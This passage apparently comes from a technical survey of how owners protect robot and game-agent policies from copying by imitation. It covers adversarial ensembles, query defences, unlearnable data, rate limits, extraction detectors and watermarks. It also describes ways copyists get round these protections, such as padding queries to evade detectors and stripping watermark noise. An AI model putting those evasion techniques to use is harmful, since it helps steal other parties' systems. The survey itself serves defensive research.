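The clone in these experiments chooses its action from the current cell alone. A clone that also remembered the previous cell could tell after one move whether it was going clockwise or anticlockwise round the van, and keep going that way. The expert's identity is hidden, but a few moves are often enough to reveal it.

Zhan and colleagues found this to be a serious problem. In preliminary tests, they trained ensembles against an observer with a recurrent network, which could use the run so far to guess which expert was acting. Whether the ensemble consisted of optimal or crippled policies, its clone performed about as well as it did, so most of the protection was lost. They conclude that an observer with a powerful enough model should be able to imitate any policy.

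A copyist may not need a recurrent network. Each run comes from a single expert, so the copyist could group runs with similar behaviour and clone one group. They could also let the copy practise in the environment, as in generative adversarial imitation learning. Zhan and colleagues left out such methods because that practice may be expensive, though it seldom is in a game.

With continuous actions, an ensemble could exploit a different weakness. Suppose one policy steers to the left of a parked van and another to the right. A clone that predicts a single command and is trained to minimise the squared error learns the average of the two and drives into the van. Diffusion policies, which many robot developers use, can avoid this by learning both routes and choosing one. Zhan and colleagues tested only discrete moves and left continuous control to later work.

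### Random answers to invalid inputs

Some copyists reveal themselves by sending inputs that never occur in normal work. *Stealthy Imitation* proposes a countermeasure to its own attack, in which the copyist queries a controller without knowing its normal input range. The owner records the lowest and highest value of each input during training. If a query falls outside that range, the controller returns a random action. Otherwise it returns the correct action, so normal operation doesn't suffer.

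Answering invalid queries at random hides where the valid range ends. Refusing to answer them would be simpler, but it would show the attacker that boundary. Random answers also disrupt the attack's search, which looks for regions where the controller is hard to imitate. Because random answers are unpredictable, the invalid regions look hard to imitate too, even though they are useless to the attacker.

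The researchers tested the countermeasure on three simulated walking or hopping bodies, giving the attacker 50 million queries for each.

| Simulated body | Copy's return, no defence | Copy's return, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98% of the original's | 0% |
| Walker2D | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 4% |

Without the defence, the attacker's estimate of the normal inputs moved 75% to 83% closer to the truth, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. With the defence, the estimate moved 6% to 9% further away.

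These results are for an attacker who doesn't know about the countermeasure. An attacker who does could send the same query twice. The controllers in the study always give the same answer to a valid query, so two different answers would reveal that the query was invalid. To fix this, the paper suggests responding to each invalid input as though it were some fixed valid input.

Anyone who records the controller at work avoids the defence, because they see only valid inputs and correct answers. This includes the customer, who is the most likely copyist of a robot policy sold as a service. The defence is also hard to apply to policies that work from camera images, because every pixel has a known range, usually 0 to 255, and a copyist can easily stay inside it.

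The random answers could also be dangerous in a working machine. During a heatwave, a cooling controller might receive a real temperature reading higher than any in its training data. It should respond with a safe default, such as full cooling, because a random action could damage the equipment. An owner who uses this defence therefore needs a way to tell the machine's own sensor readings from a stranger's queries, and could then block those queries instead of answering them randomly.

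### Data that resists training

Owners who publish images or video can alter the recording and leave the agent's behaviour alone. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that make small changes to data, imperceptible to people, so that networks trained on it learn little of use. The first such method, error-minimising noise, gives the network an easy shortcut. A publisher streaming an agent's matches might add one faint pattern to every frame in which the agent turns left and another when it turns right. A clone could then predict the recorded actions from the patterns without learning to steer by the road. It would fail in the real game, where the patterns are missing.

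This would cost the agent nothing in performance, which makes it attractive for video. Its weakness is that copyists can often remove the patterns.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, did this for still images. They first trained a diffusion model, a network that reconstructs images from noise, on similar but unprotected images. They then added random noise to each protected image until it masked the hidden pattern, and had the diffusion model remove the noise. To preserve the content, they guided the model to keep the result close to the protected image, both pixel by pixel and in general appearance. The restored images could be used as ordinary training data. The method still worked when the unprotected images differed considerably from the protected ones.

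Jiang and colleagues argue that this kind of protection works only if the copyist has no other data, which is rare. Someone copying a game agent could train the diffusion model on the many hours of video that people publish of themselves playing the same game. Getting around the protection is even easier for a neighbour who films the delivery robot, because the owner can't add anything to the neighbour's video.

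Li and colleagues describe the field as an ongoing contest between new protections and new ways to remove them. The person protecting the data is at a disadvantage because they can't change a recording after someone has downloaded it, and the copyist can keep it until a better removal method comes out.

### Tampering with recorded actions

An owner who releases logs of states and actions could also falsify some of the actions, but a copyist may be able to find the falsified parts. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) considers a learner that has a small set of demonstrations it can trust and others from teachers, some of whom deliberately give bad ones. The learner cuts every run into equal parts, then measures whether each part has the same actions in the same states as the trusted runs and how far its path is from theirs. A classifier uses both measures to accept or reject the part. The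 learner can still keep a rejected part if that part earned nearly as much reward as the trusted version, since it may show a new but valid way of doing the task.

Dasgupta tested this on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, and reports that it kept tampered demonstrations from degrading the learner's performance. A thief might get trusted runs by demonstrating the task personally, or by recording the original agent directly instead of using the owner's published log. Either would take far less effort than collecting the whole dataset.

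Developers of language models face a similar problem. Some researchers have proposed anti-distillation methods, which change a model's text so that another model trained on it learns less. Text is easy to change in this way because many wordings give the same answer. A robot arm with seven joints has some freedom too, since it can usually hold a cup in the same place with its elbow in different positions. The owner could vary the elbow's position, but a copyist could ignore the elbow and train on the position of the hand.

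*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests tampering as a defence on simulated robots and vehicles. The attacker trains a stand-in policy on 20 recorded runs of a controller that has learned to stay within safety limits, then uses the stand-in to craft adversarial examples that make the real controller break those limits. The researchers contaminated the recorded runs in five ways, but none protected the controllers consistently.

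One possible reason is that, besides learning from the recordings, the stand-in practises in a similar environment and receives the task's rewards there, so bad recordings don't spoil everything it learns. The attacker can also use safe demonstrations from another controller doing the same task, and the owner can't contaminate those.

Fan and colleagues had more success with a defence that does not prevent copying. They trained the controller so that small changes in its sensor readings had less effect on its actions, which reduced the safety violations. For an owner who mainly fears that someone will use a copy to plan an attack, making the original harder to fool may be more worthwhile than spoiling its logs.

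### Unpredictable motion near people

Defences that add randomness are easiest to accept in games. Players may enjoy an opponent that varies its style, and a racing agent that takes a corner too wide hurts nobody. A publisher could also have its agent play below full strength in public, so that records of its public games never contain its best moves.

People who share a pavement or a workshop with a robot need to anticipate where it will go, and Zhan and colleagues remark that an unpredictable robot shouldn't work alongside humans. A pedestrian can see where a delivery robot is heading if it picks one of three routes at the start and sticks to it, but not if it might turn west at any step. Choosing once per run, as an ensemble does, is therefore safer than adding noise to every action. But the owner has to test each policy in the ensemble for safety, and people nearby still have to deal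 with the detours and sudden stops that hinder the clone.

Constrained randomisation needs an extra safety rule because its tolerance applies to average returns. Suppose one action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting somebody, and the designer counts a collision as a loss of 100. This lowers the action's value by only 0.1, which is within a tolerance of 0.5. The agent would then sometimes pick that action at random, even when a harmless one is available. The owner has to remove such actions before the agent chooses, however small the average loss.

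A defence that works can also make the copy dangerous. Zhan and colleagues point out that the owner can replace the reward in the second half of the objective to choose what makes a clone useless. For example, the owner could train the ensemble so that its clone moves unpredictably, hoping that nobody would dare to deploy it, but a careless thief might do so anyway. A clone that stands still outside the customer's door is a nuisance, but one that averages two routes and drives into a parked van could injure a passer-by.

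## Defences that limit what an observer sees

The delivery robot's owner can give observers less to record without changing how the robot drives. In this approach, restricted observation, the owner can withhold the policy's inputs, its exact commands, the records of its runs or repeated access to it. The table shows how withholding each of these affects the four levels of access (query access, normal operation, records and video).

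| Withheld | Access it removes | What a copyist still has | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | None outright, but logs and video have gaps | Actions with part of the state | Owner needs an input that matters and that outsiders can't sense |
| Exact commands | Exact records, for eavesdroppers | Video | Technicians lose data they use to find faults |
| Replays, logs and footage | Records | Normal operation, and video where the agent works in public | Players, researchers and investigators lose evidence |
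| Repeated access | Unlimited queries and runs | Whatever an ordinary customer may do | Delays, outages and wrongly blocked customers |

None of these defences stops a neighbour from filming a robot in the street, so its owner depends mostly on the neighbour being unable to see the robot's inputs. Hiding inputs offers little protection against a customer with query access, because the customer supplies them.

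### When a copyist can ignore a hidden input

Chen and colleagues write that when a task has hidden states, an observer copying the agent can use the visible pairs of states and actions and ignore the rest. They didn't test this approach, and it can fail badly.

Suppose the robot's route now crosses a road. A traffic light sends its colour to the robot by radio, and the neighbour can't see the lamp from the window. In half of the runs, the light is green when the robot arrives, and the robot crosses at once. In the other half, the light stays red for another 10 seconds. The robot makes a decision once a second, so it chooses to wait ten times and then crosses.

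For every two runs, the neighbour records ten waits and two crossings, all in what looks like the same state. A clone trained on this log crosses with a probability of 1/6 each second, whatever colour the light is. If it arrives with 10 seconds of red left, its chance of waiting until the light changes is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. In the other 84% of cases, it drives into the road on red. Recording more deliveries won't help, because it only makes the estimate of 1/6 more precise.

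*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when a clone can match the original's reward without seeing all of its inputs. In the paper's example, a drone films motorway traffic from above but can't see the tail light of the car in front, which drivers react to. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always scores 1. A clone that reproduces exactly how often the driver accelerates in each visible situation averages 0.5, and so would any other rule based on the visible data.

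Their method starts with a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which. Let X be the action, Y the reward and L the hidden input. At the crossing, the light influences both what the robot does and whether crossing is safe, so the diagram contains the path X ← L → Y. The copyist needs a set Z of visible quantities, none of them affected by the action, that accounts for every such path. Formally,

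Y is independent of X given Z, once the arrows leading out of X are deleted.

Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effects, so any association left between X and Y must come from something else, such as the light. If a suitable Z exists, the copyist can match the original's performance by cloning P(x | z), the frequency of each action given Z. Otherwise, no method can guarantee a match from the log and the diagram alone.

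The advice to ignore a hidden input is therefore sound when the input affects the reward only through the action. For example, on a day without the van, the office might tell the robot by radio which of the three shortest routes to take. The neighbour's clone would pick one of them at random and still earn 7.

A clone is also safe when the observer can see what causes the danger. For example, if moving cars are the only hazard and a neighbour copying a robot can film them, a clone that reacts to the cars will be as safe as the original, even without receiving the traffic light's signal.

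A clone can also do worse by using everything it can see. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the motorway problem in which the log also shows whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car reacts to both the hidden tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. Once the clone takes the braking into account, the tail light becomes associated with the weather, and therefore with the reward. For example, if the left-hand car brakes when no tail light is on, bad weather is the more likely cause.

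Training a clone on every visible input isn't always best. On synthetic data, a clone that used only the front car's speed came within 0.0018 of the driver's distribution of rewards, while one that also used the braking was off by 0.2937. A real copyist, however, would have to guess the causal diagram.

When the condition fails, the copyist may still succeed in a particular case. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for a visible result through which the action has all its effect on the reward, then adjusts the clone until that result occurs as often as it did for the original. In a test with images of handwritten digits, this reduced the error from 0.1900 to 0.0634. It wouldn't help the clone at the crossing, because a clone that ignores the light can avoid crossing on red only by never crossing at all.

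The theorem covers a single decision. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends it to runs with many decisions, where the imitator and the demonstrator have different sensors.

### A sensor of the copyist's own

An input from the shared surroundings is hidden only from observers who lack the right sensor. The neighbour could buy a radio receiver and record the traffic light's signal alongside the video. A clone trained on both recordings, and fitted with the same receiver, would learn to wait on red.

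A robot's internal state is harder to observe. The neighbour can't measure its battery charge from a window, but can guess that it sometimes turns back because the battery is low, and program the clone to return home when its own battery runs low. The clone can do its job without the original's exact threshold, but this shortcut is less useful to someone who wants a faithful copy.

The owner can also create a secret key that the policy takes as input. Gong and colleagues describe PRoP, a method for robots adapted to one person's preferences. The correct key alters signals inside the network and switches on the personal behaviour. Without the key, the policy falls back on its general behaviour, so a stranger who runs it learns nothing about the user. But PRoP doesn't hide what the robot does while the key is in use, so a camera in the room could still record the personal behaviour.

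### What the history of a run reveals

Some hidden facts stay the same throughout a run, and the robot's experiences gradually reveal them. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found that a copy with a memory can often take advantage of this if it trains on its own runs, but may become stuck if it trains only on the original's log.

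In the simplest problem, one of five levers is correct for the whole run. The original agent has the correct answer and usually pulls that lever. The copy starts without the answer, but after each pull it receives a plus or minus signal, which is sometimes wrong. A sensible strategy for the copy would be to try several levers and settle on the one with the best results.

Suppose the original pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. The copy first picks lever 1 at random and gets a minus. A minus is four times as likely if lever 1 is wrong as if it is right, so the copy should try another lever.

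A copy trained on the log treats its own first pull as if the original had made it. In the log, a pull of lever 1 is 0.9/0.025 = 36 times as likely when lever 1 is correct as when lever 2 is. If the copy pulls lever 1 first and gets a minus, the minus cuts those odds by a factor of only 4, so the copy still favours lever 1 over each of the others by 9 to 1. If it pulls lever 1 again and gets another minus, the odds rise to 81 to 1.

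Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In the settings where it occurred, the copy kept repeating its first choice and was right in only one run in five, even after 2,000 pulls. Slightly more reliable feedback can prevent this. If the feedback were wrong only 1% of the time, a minus would count against lever 1 by a factor of 99, which outweighs the factor of 36, and the copy would switch levers.

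A copy that trains on its own runs learns that its early pulls were guesses and relies on the feedback. It matched the original in every setting where the feedback carried any information. These copies were idealised and computed the odds exactly, but trained networks showed a similar pattern. In one test, a simulated running body had to reach a target speed. Only the original could see the target, but the copy could see whether the body's speed was above or below it. Giving a behaviour-cloned copy the last five steps made it worse on average. DAgger, which queries the original about states the copy reaches, showed no such sharp decline.

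Hiding inputs works best when access is also limited. A copyist who can query the original, or let the copy practise in the environment, can learn to use the history properly. A copyist who has only a log may make the copy worse by trying to use the history.

Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for practice requires that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and that the copy can recover from its early mistakes. It also concerns the average reward over a very long run, in which those mistakes hardly count. The crossing meets neither requirement, because each arrival brings a new light and the first mistake may end the run in a collision with a lorry. Later theory in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) allows the hidden fact to change during a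 run and treats a fixed one as a special case.

A hidden input protects a policy only if it changes which action is right. In an adversarial policy ensemble, the hidden input is the choice of expert, which doesn't change the right action, so a copy with a memory can imitate any one expert without performing worse.

### Encrypting commands and withholding records

A robot's owner can encrypt the messages between its computer and its motors, which leaves an eavesdropper with only video, sound and the timing of the messages. But encryption helps only if the software applies it correctly. Researchers cited by Gong and colleagues found flaws in SROS2, the security tools for the robot framework ROS 2. These flaws let intruders read restricted messages and publish where they had no permission. In another study, a tampered installation package stole the robot's security credentials. Liu and colleagues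 find that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to robot middleware and networks, so there may be more such flaws.

Encryption doesn't hide commands from someone who legitimately controls the robot receiving them. If a hosted policy runs a customer's robot arm, the customer's equipment has to decrypt each command to carry it out, so the customer can read it. The provider can prevent this by supplying a sealed controller, but then the customer's technicians can't use the commands to work out why the arm is dropping parcels.

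Game publishers have more control over records. A publisher can show highlights instead of offering replay files, or remove the exact inputs from the files. It can also delay releasing the files until it has changed the rules or units, which makes the old matches less useful to a copyist. A copyist can still play against the agent and record the matches, but that takes longer than downloading an archive. How long it takes depends on how often the publisher lets one person play.

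### Rate limits and remote inference

*A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) describes rate limiting as a budget for the number of queries a service allows within a time window. It is hard to set a budget that stops copying without also stopping normal use.

A packing robot that requests one chunk of actions a second makes 28,800 requests in an eight-hour shift. The provider has to allow all of them to keep the robot working, but this lets the customer record 480 packing runs, which might be enough to clone the job. A request limit set at the level of ordinary use still restricts a customer who wants to label thousands of hours of stored images.

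Usage limits are more practical for games, since few people play all day. If a publisher allowed each account ten matches a day against its agent, one account would need almost two years to collect 7,257 matches, the number OpenAI Five played in public. With 73 accounts, it would take ten days. Requiring a payment card or proof of identity makes extra accounts harder to get, but also puts off honest players. A determined copyist may still open thousands of accounts, judging by the 24,000 in Anthropic's accusation.

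The owner must keep control of the policy to enforce a limit. One way is remote inference, which runs the policy on the owner's servers and keeps the weights off the customer's machine. The owner can then count requests, close accounts and replace the model without touching the robot. But the customer still receives the actions and can clone the policy from them.

It also makes the robot depend on a connection. A delivery robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 20 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second. Sending several actions at once keeps the robot moving, but it can't react to a dog that appears partway through them unless a local controller can stop it. A low rate limit would be worse, because the robot could run out of requests in the middle of a road, which no responsible provider would allow.

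Providers can add contractual limits to the technical ones. In 2025, Google offered access through an interface to Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that reasons about a robot's surroundings and plans its tasks. The interface's terms forbade customers from using it to develop competing models.

### Detecting a copyist from the queries

A service can also check each customer's queries for unusual patterns. *PRADA* (2018), an early detector for image classifiers, measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one in the same class. It assumes that honest customers' distances follow a bell curve, and flags customers whose distances don't. This works against copyists who make small systematic changes to a few starting images, because those changes produce distances that don't fit the curve.

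A copyist can hide such queries among harmless ones. In one of the paper's tests, on a traffic-sign classifier, the copyist had to add 41,160 dummy queries to 6,680 attack queries to avoid detection, which multiplied the total by about seven. This would be expensive if the service charged for each query.

Other attacks evaded PRADA without dummy queries. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images, and that the detector responded too slowly for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) finds PRADA unsuitable against copyists who send ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection, such as photographs of clothes sent to a classifier of handwritten digits. Each paper proposes a rival method, an attack in the first and a defence in the second, but both show that a detector tuned to one kind of strange query misses others.

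Newer detectors for language models compare whole batches of traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) represents a batch as a mixture,

(1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a,

where P_b is the distribution of honest queries, P_a that of the copyist's queries, and ρ the copyist's share of the batch. The detector measures how far a batch is from a stored sample of honest traffic. This doesn't require knowing in advance which attack to expect.

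The method fails if the copyist's queries have the same distribution as everyone else's. P_a then equals P_b, so the mixture is P_b whatever the value of ρ, and no test on the content of the queries can separate copying from normal use. *MISLEADER* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers and uses a different kind of defence instead of detection. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) notes that query detectors can't use the model's responses or information about how the copyist trains, so they have only the queries to work with.

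Normal use is usually the best source of data for someone copying an agent. Chen and colleagues suggest that owners might recognise imitation learning by its query patterns, but they also say in the same paper that this is hard because their copyist uses only normal states. The second statement is more convincing, because a player who records a hundred ordinary matches looks like any other keen player, and a neighbour watching a robot through a window sends no queries.

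Copyists are easier to detect when they need to see how the agent acts in unusual situations. Someone using DAgger queries the agent about the odd states that early copies reach, and the attack in *Stealthy Imitation* starts by sending inputs outside the normal range. An owner who watches for such queries could force the copyist back to normal play, where the copy learns less about recovering from mistakes. But the detector would have to be very accurate. If 10 of a game's 100,000 players are copyists, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would give the publisher about 1,000 false alarms and nine correct detections.

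### Who else needs the records

The records that someone could use to copy an agent also let outsiders check how it behaves. After AlphaStar's first matches in January 2019, *StarCraft* players studied the replays and complained that the agent issued commands in bursts no person could match. DeepMind tightened the limits on its actions before the later games on the public ladder. Without replays, the players would have had to take DeepMind's word that the contest was fair. Researchers also benefit from access to agents. They found KataGo's blind spot by playing against it without restriction and using its network.

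People's safety can depend on a robot's records. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco just after another car had hit her, then dragged her along the road. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal road-safety regulator, and in 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Investigators need the original data in such cases because the company that holds it may have a reason to withhold some of it.

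Gong and colleagues argue that the records needed to investigate a robot's failure are often missing already. An investigator may need the model's update history, a trace of its decisions and the deployment logs to establish which part failed and who is responsible. The model, the robot and the cloud service may come from different companies, and the logs may be incomplete, inaccessible or too private to share. An owner who deletes logs to hinder copying would make such investigations harder.

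Owners also have good reasons for caution. They can't recall a log once it is public, and a household robot's log may show the inside of someone's home. A rule requiring every company to publish complete records would most benefit the competitors that had invested the least. Even disclosure to a regulator carries some risk, since files can leak or be released through a public records request.

Limiting what observers see conflicts with accident investigation less than it seems to. An investigator usually needs the minutes around one crash, while a copyist needs many runs, preferably successful ones, because a recording of a robot failing is a poor demonstration of its task. Owners can therefore keep full logs and give investigators the relevant parts in confidence without exposing much of the policy, so the need for secrecy from competitors doesn't justify withholding these records from investigators.

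Players and independent researchers are harder to satisfy, because they often want large numbers of ordinary runs, which are also the best training data. An owner could let them study the logs on the owner's computers and take away only their results, but the owner would then decide who gets access and which questions they may ask. Publishing every log of a retired game agent would do the owner almost no harm, but doing the same for a packing policy that customers still pay for would give competitors the data they need to clone it.

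## Recognising a copy after the fact

If someone copies a policy despite these defences, its owner may want to prove that it was copied. A watermark is a secret pattern that the owner adds to the policy's behaviour beforehand, and a fingerprint is a pattern that the behaviour already has. Either is useful as evidence only if copies show the pattern and unrelated policies don't.

If a rival's delivery robot behaves suspiciously like the owner's, there are three possible explanations. The rival may have stolen the owner's weights and be running them, perhaps after further training. The rival may be reselling the owner's service under another company's name, with the owner's policy still choosing every action. Or the rival may have trained a new network by imitation, in which case the robot contains none of the owner's software. Most published tests are for stolen weights or resold services,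 and they can miss an imitation completely.

### Secret trigger sequences

In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) presented what they believed was the first watermark for policies. They taught a Cart-Pole agent a second, secret task with four states that never occur in the ordinary one. In these states the cart is at −5 or 5, outside its usual range of 4.8 either side of the centre, and the pole leans 25 degrees, past the usual limit of 24. In each state one of the two possible pushes is correct and leads to the next state, and the fourth state leads back to the first. A correct push earns 1 point, while a wrong one loses 1 point and ends the run.

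To test a suspected copy, the owner feeds it the secret states and adds up its points. The marked agent scored 500 out of 500 on both Cart-Pole and the secret task. Three unmarked agents also scored 500 on Cart-Pole, but only 1.4 to 2.81 on the secret task.

This is weaker evidence than it appears from the scores. With four states and two possible pushes in each, there are only 16 patterns of response. If unmarked agents respond arbitrarily to impossible states, about one in 16 will follow the whole loop by chance and also score 500. Three agents are too few to rule this out. A loop of 20 states would reduce the chance to about one in a million, but Behzadan and Hsu note that training takes more computation when the sequence is more complex.

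The test can catch a stolen file, or a resold service that passes its inputs on unchanged. But a thief who expects the test can add a check that rejects any cart position beyond 4.8.

A watermark that depends on a secret trigger doesn't identify a policy copied by imitation. Chen and colleagues' watermarked Cart-Pole agents make a secret series of pushes when the cart is at position −5. Someone who records an agent at work never sees the cart there, so the log contains no examples of those pushes for the clone to learn from. This is why the copies that Chen and colleagues made lacked the trigger behaviour.

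Temporal watermarks, a 2021 scheme from largely the same team, make the agent take secret actions in certain "safe states", according to Amir and colleagues. If these states come up in ordinary runs, someone copying the agent may record the secret actions and pass them on to the clone, so such a watermark is more likely to survive imitation.

### Testing for shared weaknesses

An owner who never added a watermark can look for a fingerprint. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) uses an agent's own weaknesses as the fingerprint. It searches for a mask, a faint pattern that changes the original agent's actions when added to almost any frame of a game but has little effect on agents that other people trained.

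Let r be the mask, s a game frame, and a_V and a_i the actions that the original V and an independent agent i take on the clean frame. The search looks for the mask that maximises

loss_V(s + r, a_V) − loss_i(s + r, a_i),

where the loss is high when a network gives a low probability to the action it took before. The second term counts only when both agents chose the same action on the clean frame, and the search averages it over several independent agents. A limit on how far r may change any pixel keeps the mask faint. If both agents move up in some frame, a good mask makes the original do something else while the other agent still moves up.

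To test a suspect, a judge briefly adds the masks to the frames the suspect sees during a game. The judge counts how often the suspect takes the same action as the original would in those frames, and calls it a copy if the agreement exceeds a threshold. With six agents and two Atari games, Tekgul and Asokan report 100% agreement on stolen copies and no false accusations. The method also withstood fine-tuning and pruning, which removes some of a network's weights.

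In FLARE's scenario, the thief starts with the leaked policy, so the 100% result doesn't apply to copies made by imitation. A clone learns what the original does in clean frames, not how it responds to the mask. The clone may still share some of the original's weaknesses, but someone would have to run FLARE on imitated copies to find out whether it shares enough of them to be recognised.

FLARE works only for agents that choose from a list of actions. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* tested a different kind of adversarial input on robot policies. These inputs succeeded against the owner's model 52.3% of the time and against a clean model 76.15% of the time, so they didn't identify the owner's model. But the paper adapted them from an attack meant to make robots fail, and didn't search for weaknesses unique to one policy as FLARE does.

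### Hiding a signal in a robot's noise

Amir and colleagues wanted a watermark that an auditor could detect by filming a robot, without choosing its inputs or reading its commands. Their method, Colored Noise Coherency, dates from December 2025 and relies on the randomness in many policies trained by reinforcement learning. At step k, such a policy computes an average action μ and a spread Σ, and carries out

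a_k = μ + Σ × ε_k,

where ε_k is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If μ is a speed of 1 metre a second and Σ is 0.05, most commands fall between 0.9 and 1.1.

Normally each ε_k is independent of the one before. To add the watermark, the owner replaces these numbers with a secret series:

1. Generate random-looking numbers from a secret seed.
2. Filter out every frequency outside a secret band, so that the series rises and falls at, say, one to two cycles a second.
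3. Rescale the series to a standard deviation of 1.

Each number in the series still follows the same bell curve, but successive numbers are now related, so a high one is likely to be next to another high one. That relationship can disturb the robot if the owner picks the wrong frequency band. A band of 1.2 to 2.49 hertz interfered with a simulated pendulum's balancing, while a band of 0.1 to 1.5 hertz did not.

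The auditor has the secret seed and band, so they can regenerate the series W and compare it with G, the glimpse sequence of speeds estimated from film. They don't know how fast the policy runs, so they stretch W to fit several possible rates and keep the best match. The comparison uses spectral coherency, which acts like a correlation coefficient for each frequency f:

C(f) = S_WG(f) / √(S_WW(f) × S_GG(f)).

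S_WW and S_GG are the power of the two signals at that frequency, and S_WG measures how consistently they vary together. The detector averages the size of C over the secret band.

Coherency is useful here because the robot's physics cancels out of it. Suppose the body multiplies each frequency of the noise by an unknown factor H to produce movement. Then S_WG is H × S_WW, S_GG is |H|² × S_WW, and |C| is 1 whatever H is. A heavy robot and a light one score the same, provided their physics is linear and doesn't change over time.

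Real film also contains the robot's ordinary movement and measurement errors. These add to S_GG but not to S_WG, so coherency falls. If SINR is the power of the watermark in the film divided by the power of everything else at that frequency, then

|C|² = SINR / (SINR + 1).

When the watermark is as strong as everything else, the ratio is 1 and |C| is 0.71. At a ratio of 0.1, |C| is still 0.30. The detector averages over segments of a limited recording, so unrelated signals don't score exactly 0. With 5,000 samples in segments of 64, two unrelated signals would score about 0.1, well below 0.30.

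### What the robot tests showed

Amir and colleagues tested the watermark on a simulated navigating robot, a pendulum and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Detection was close to perfect on all three, including from rendered video, and about 1,000 policy decisions were usually enough for it. The watermark didn't reduce the policies' rewards.

They also put a marked policy on a RoboMaster, a small wheeled robot, and had it drive to random targets. In 40 trials of 50 seconds each, their method was among the best at detecting the mark. Another method hid a few steady waves in the movement. Its mark was just as detectable in the simulated tasks, but its detector also responded when given the wrong key, so one company could use it to claim another company's robot.

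A motion-capture system tracked the real robot's position more precisely than an ordinary camera would. Every camera in the study had a clear, steady view. Detection still worked when the researchers discarded 200 frames at random or tilted the viewpoint by up to about 60 degrees, but they left robots partly hidden by people or objects for later work.

Researchers tested whether the watermark could be removed by adding random noise to the commands. HalfCheetah's watermark remained detectable even when the noise overwhelmed the original actions. On the pendulum, a modest amount of noise prevented detection, but it also ruined the balancing.

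Amir and colleagues are less convincing about filters. They argue that a thief who works out the secret band and removes those frequencies from the commands also damages the robot's behaviour. But they tested this on an artificial policy with 60% of its own signal inside the band. They advise owners to choose a band that the robot hardly uses, and a filter would do much less harm there.

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* reports that such a filter worked against a simpler mark, a wave between 1 and 2 hertz added to a robot's commands. The filter cut the detection score by about 90% and changed the commands only slightly. This suggests that Colored Noise Coherency may also be vulnerable, but it isn't a direct test, because band-limited noise is harder to spot than a steady wave.

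The method catches someone who resells the service or runs a sealed copy of the software. It is less useful against a thief who can read and edit the files, because the secret noise comes from the code that draws the actions, not from the weights. The thief can substitute ordinary noise, or remove the noise and always take the average action μ. The method also doesn't apply to policies that have no randomness.

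### Would imitation erase the noise?

A behaviour-cloned copy learns what the original tends to do in each situation. Over many recorded visits to similar situations, the secret noise averages out like any other noise, so the copy learns μ and perhaps Σ. When it runs, it draws its own noise, unrelated to the secret series.

The clone may still pick up a faint trace. Each number in the series follows the usual bell curve when taken alone, but may not once the robot's observation is known. If the last few numbers were high, the robot is moving slightly faster than usual and the next number is probably high too. A clone whose observations include its own speed could therefore learn to stay fast a little longer. Its motion would then vary at roughly the right frequencies but at the wrong times, and the detector checks for a match with the exact series. A clone could learn the series only in special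 conditions, for example if the noise restarted from the same point in every run and the clone's observations included the time elapsed.

Amir and colleagues accept that distillation may remove their watermark, but they didn't test whether it does. The closest experiment comes from a 2026 scheme that also hides its signal in a policy's random numbers.

### Marking the seed of a robot's actions

Many vision-language-action models start each chunk of actions from random numbers, called the seed, and refine them into movements. The scheme in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, from June 2026, mixes a secret into some of these seeds:

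marked seed = √(1 − β²) × ordinary seed + β × secret numbers.

The square root keeps the overall spread the same. The experiments set β to 1, so the marked chunks started from the secret numbers alone. Each run had at most five marked chunks.

An auditor has to work backwards from the executed commands y to the seed. They search for the seed z that minimises

‖F(z, o) − y‖² / 2σ² + λ‖z‖² / 2,

where F is the owner's model, o is the robot's observation, and σ and λ set the balance between the two terms. The first term requires the seed to explain the commands and the second rules out improbable seeds. The auditor then compares the recovered seeds with the owner's key and with 32 decoy keys, and adds up the results over several runs. Film from the street isn't enough for this, because the auditor needs the observations and commands from inside the suspect's system.

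The researchers tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and LingBot-VA, a world-action model, on simulated tasks for one and two arms.

| Model and robot | Separation from one run | Detection from 16 runs | Detection after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, one arm | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, two arms | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, one arm | 0.90 | 100% | 84% |
| π0.5, two arms | 0.85 | 100% | 100% |

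Separation is the probability that a marked run scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance level. The detection rates use a threshold that should wrongly flag 1% of unmarked groups. The last column is an average over standard amounts of clipping, smoothing, jitter and delay, also with 16 runs. Adding the mark changed task success by −4 to +7 percentage points.

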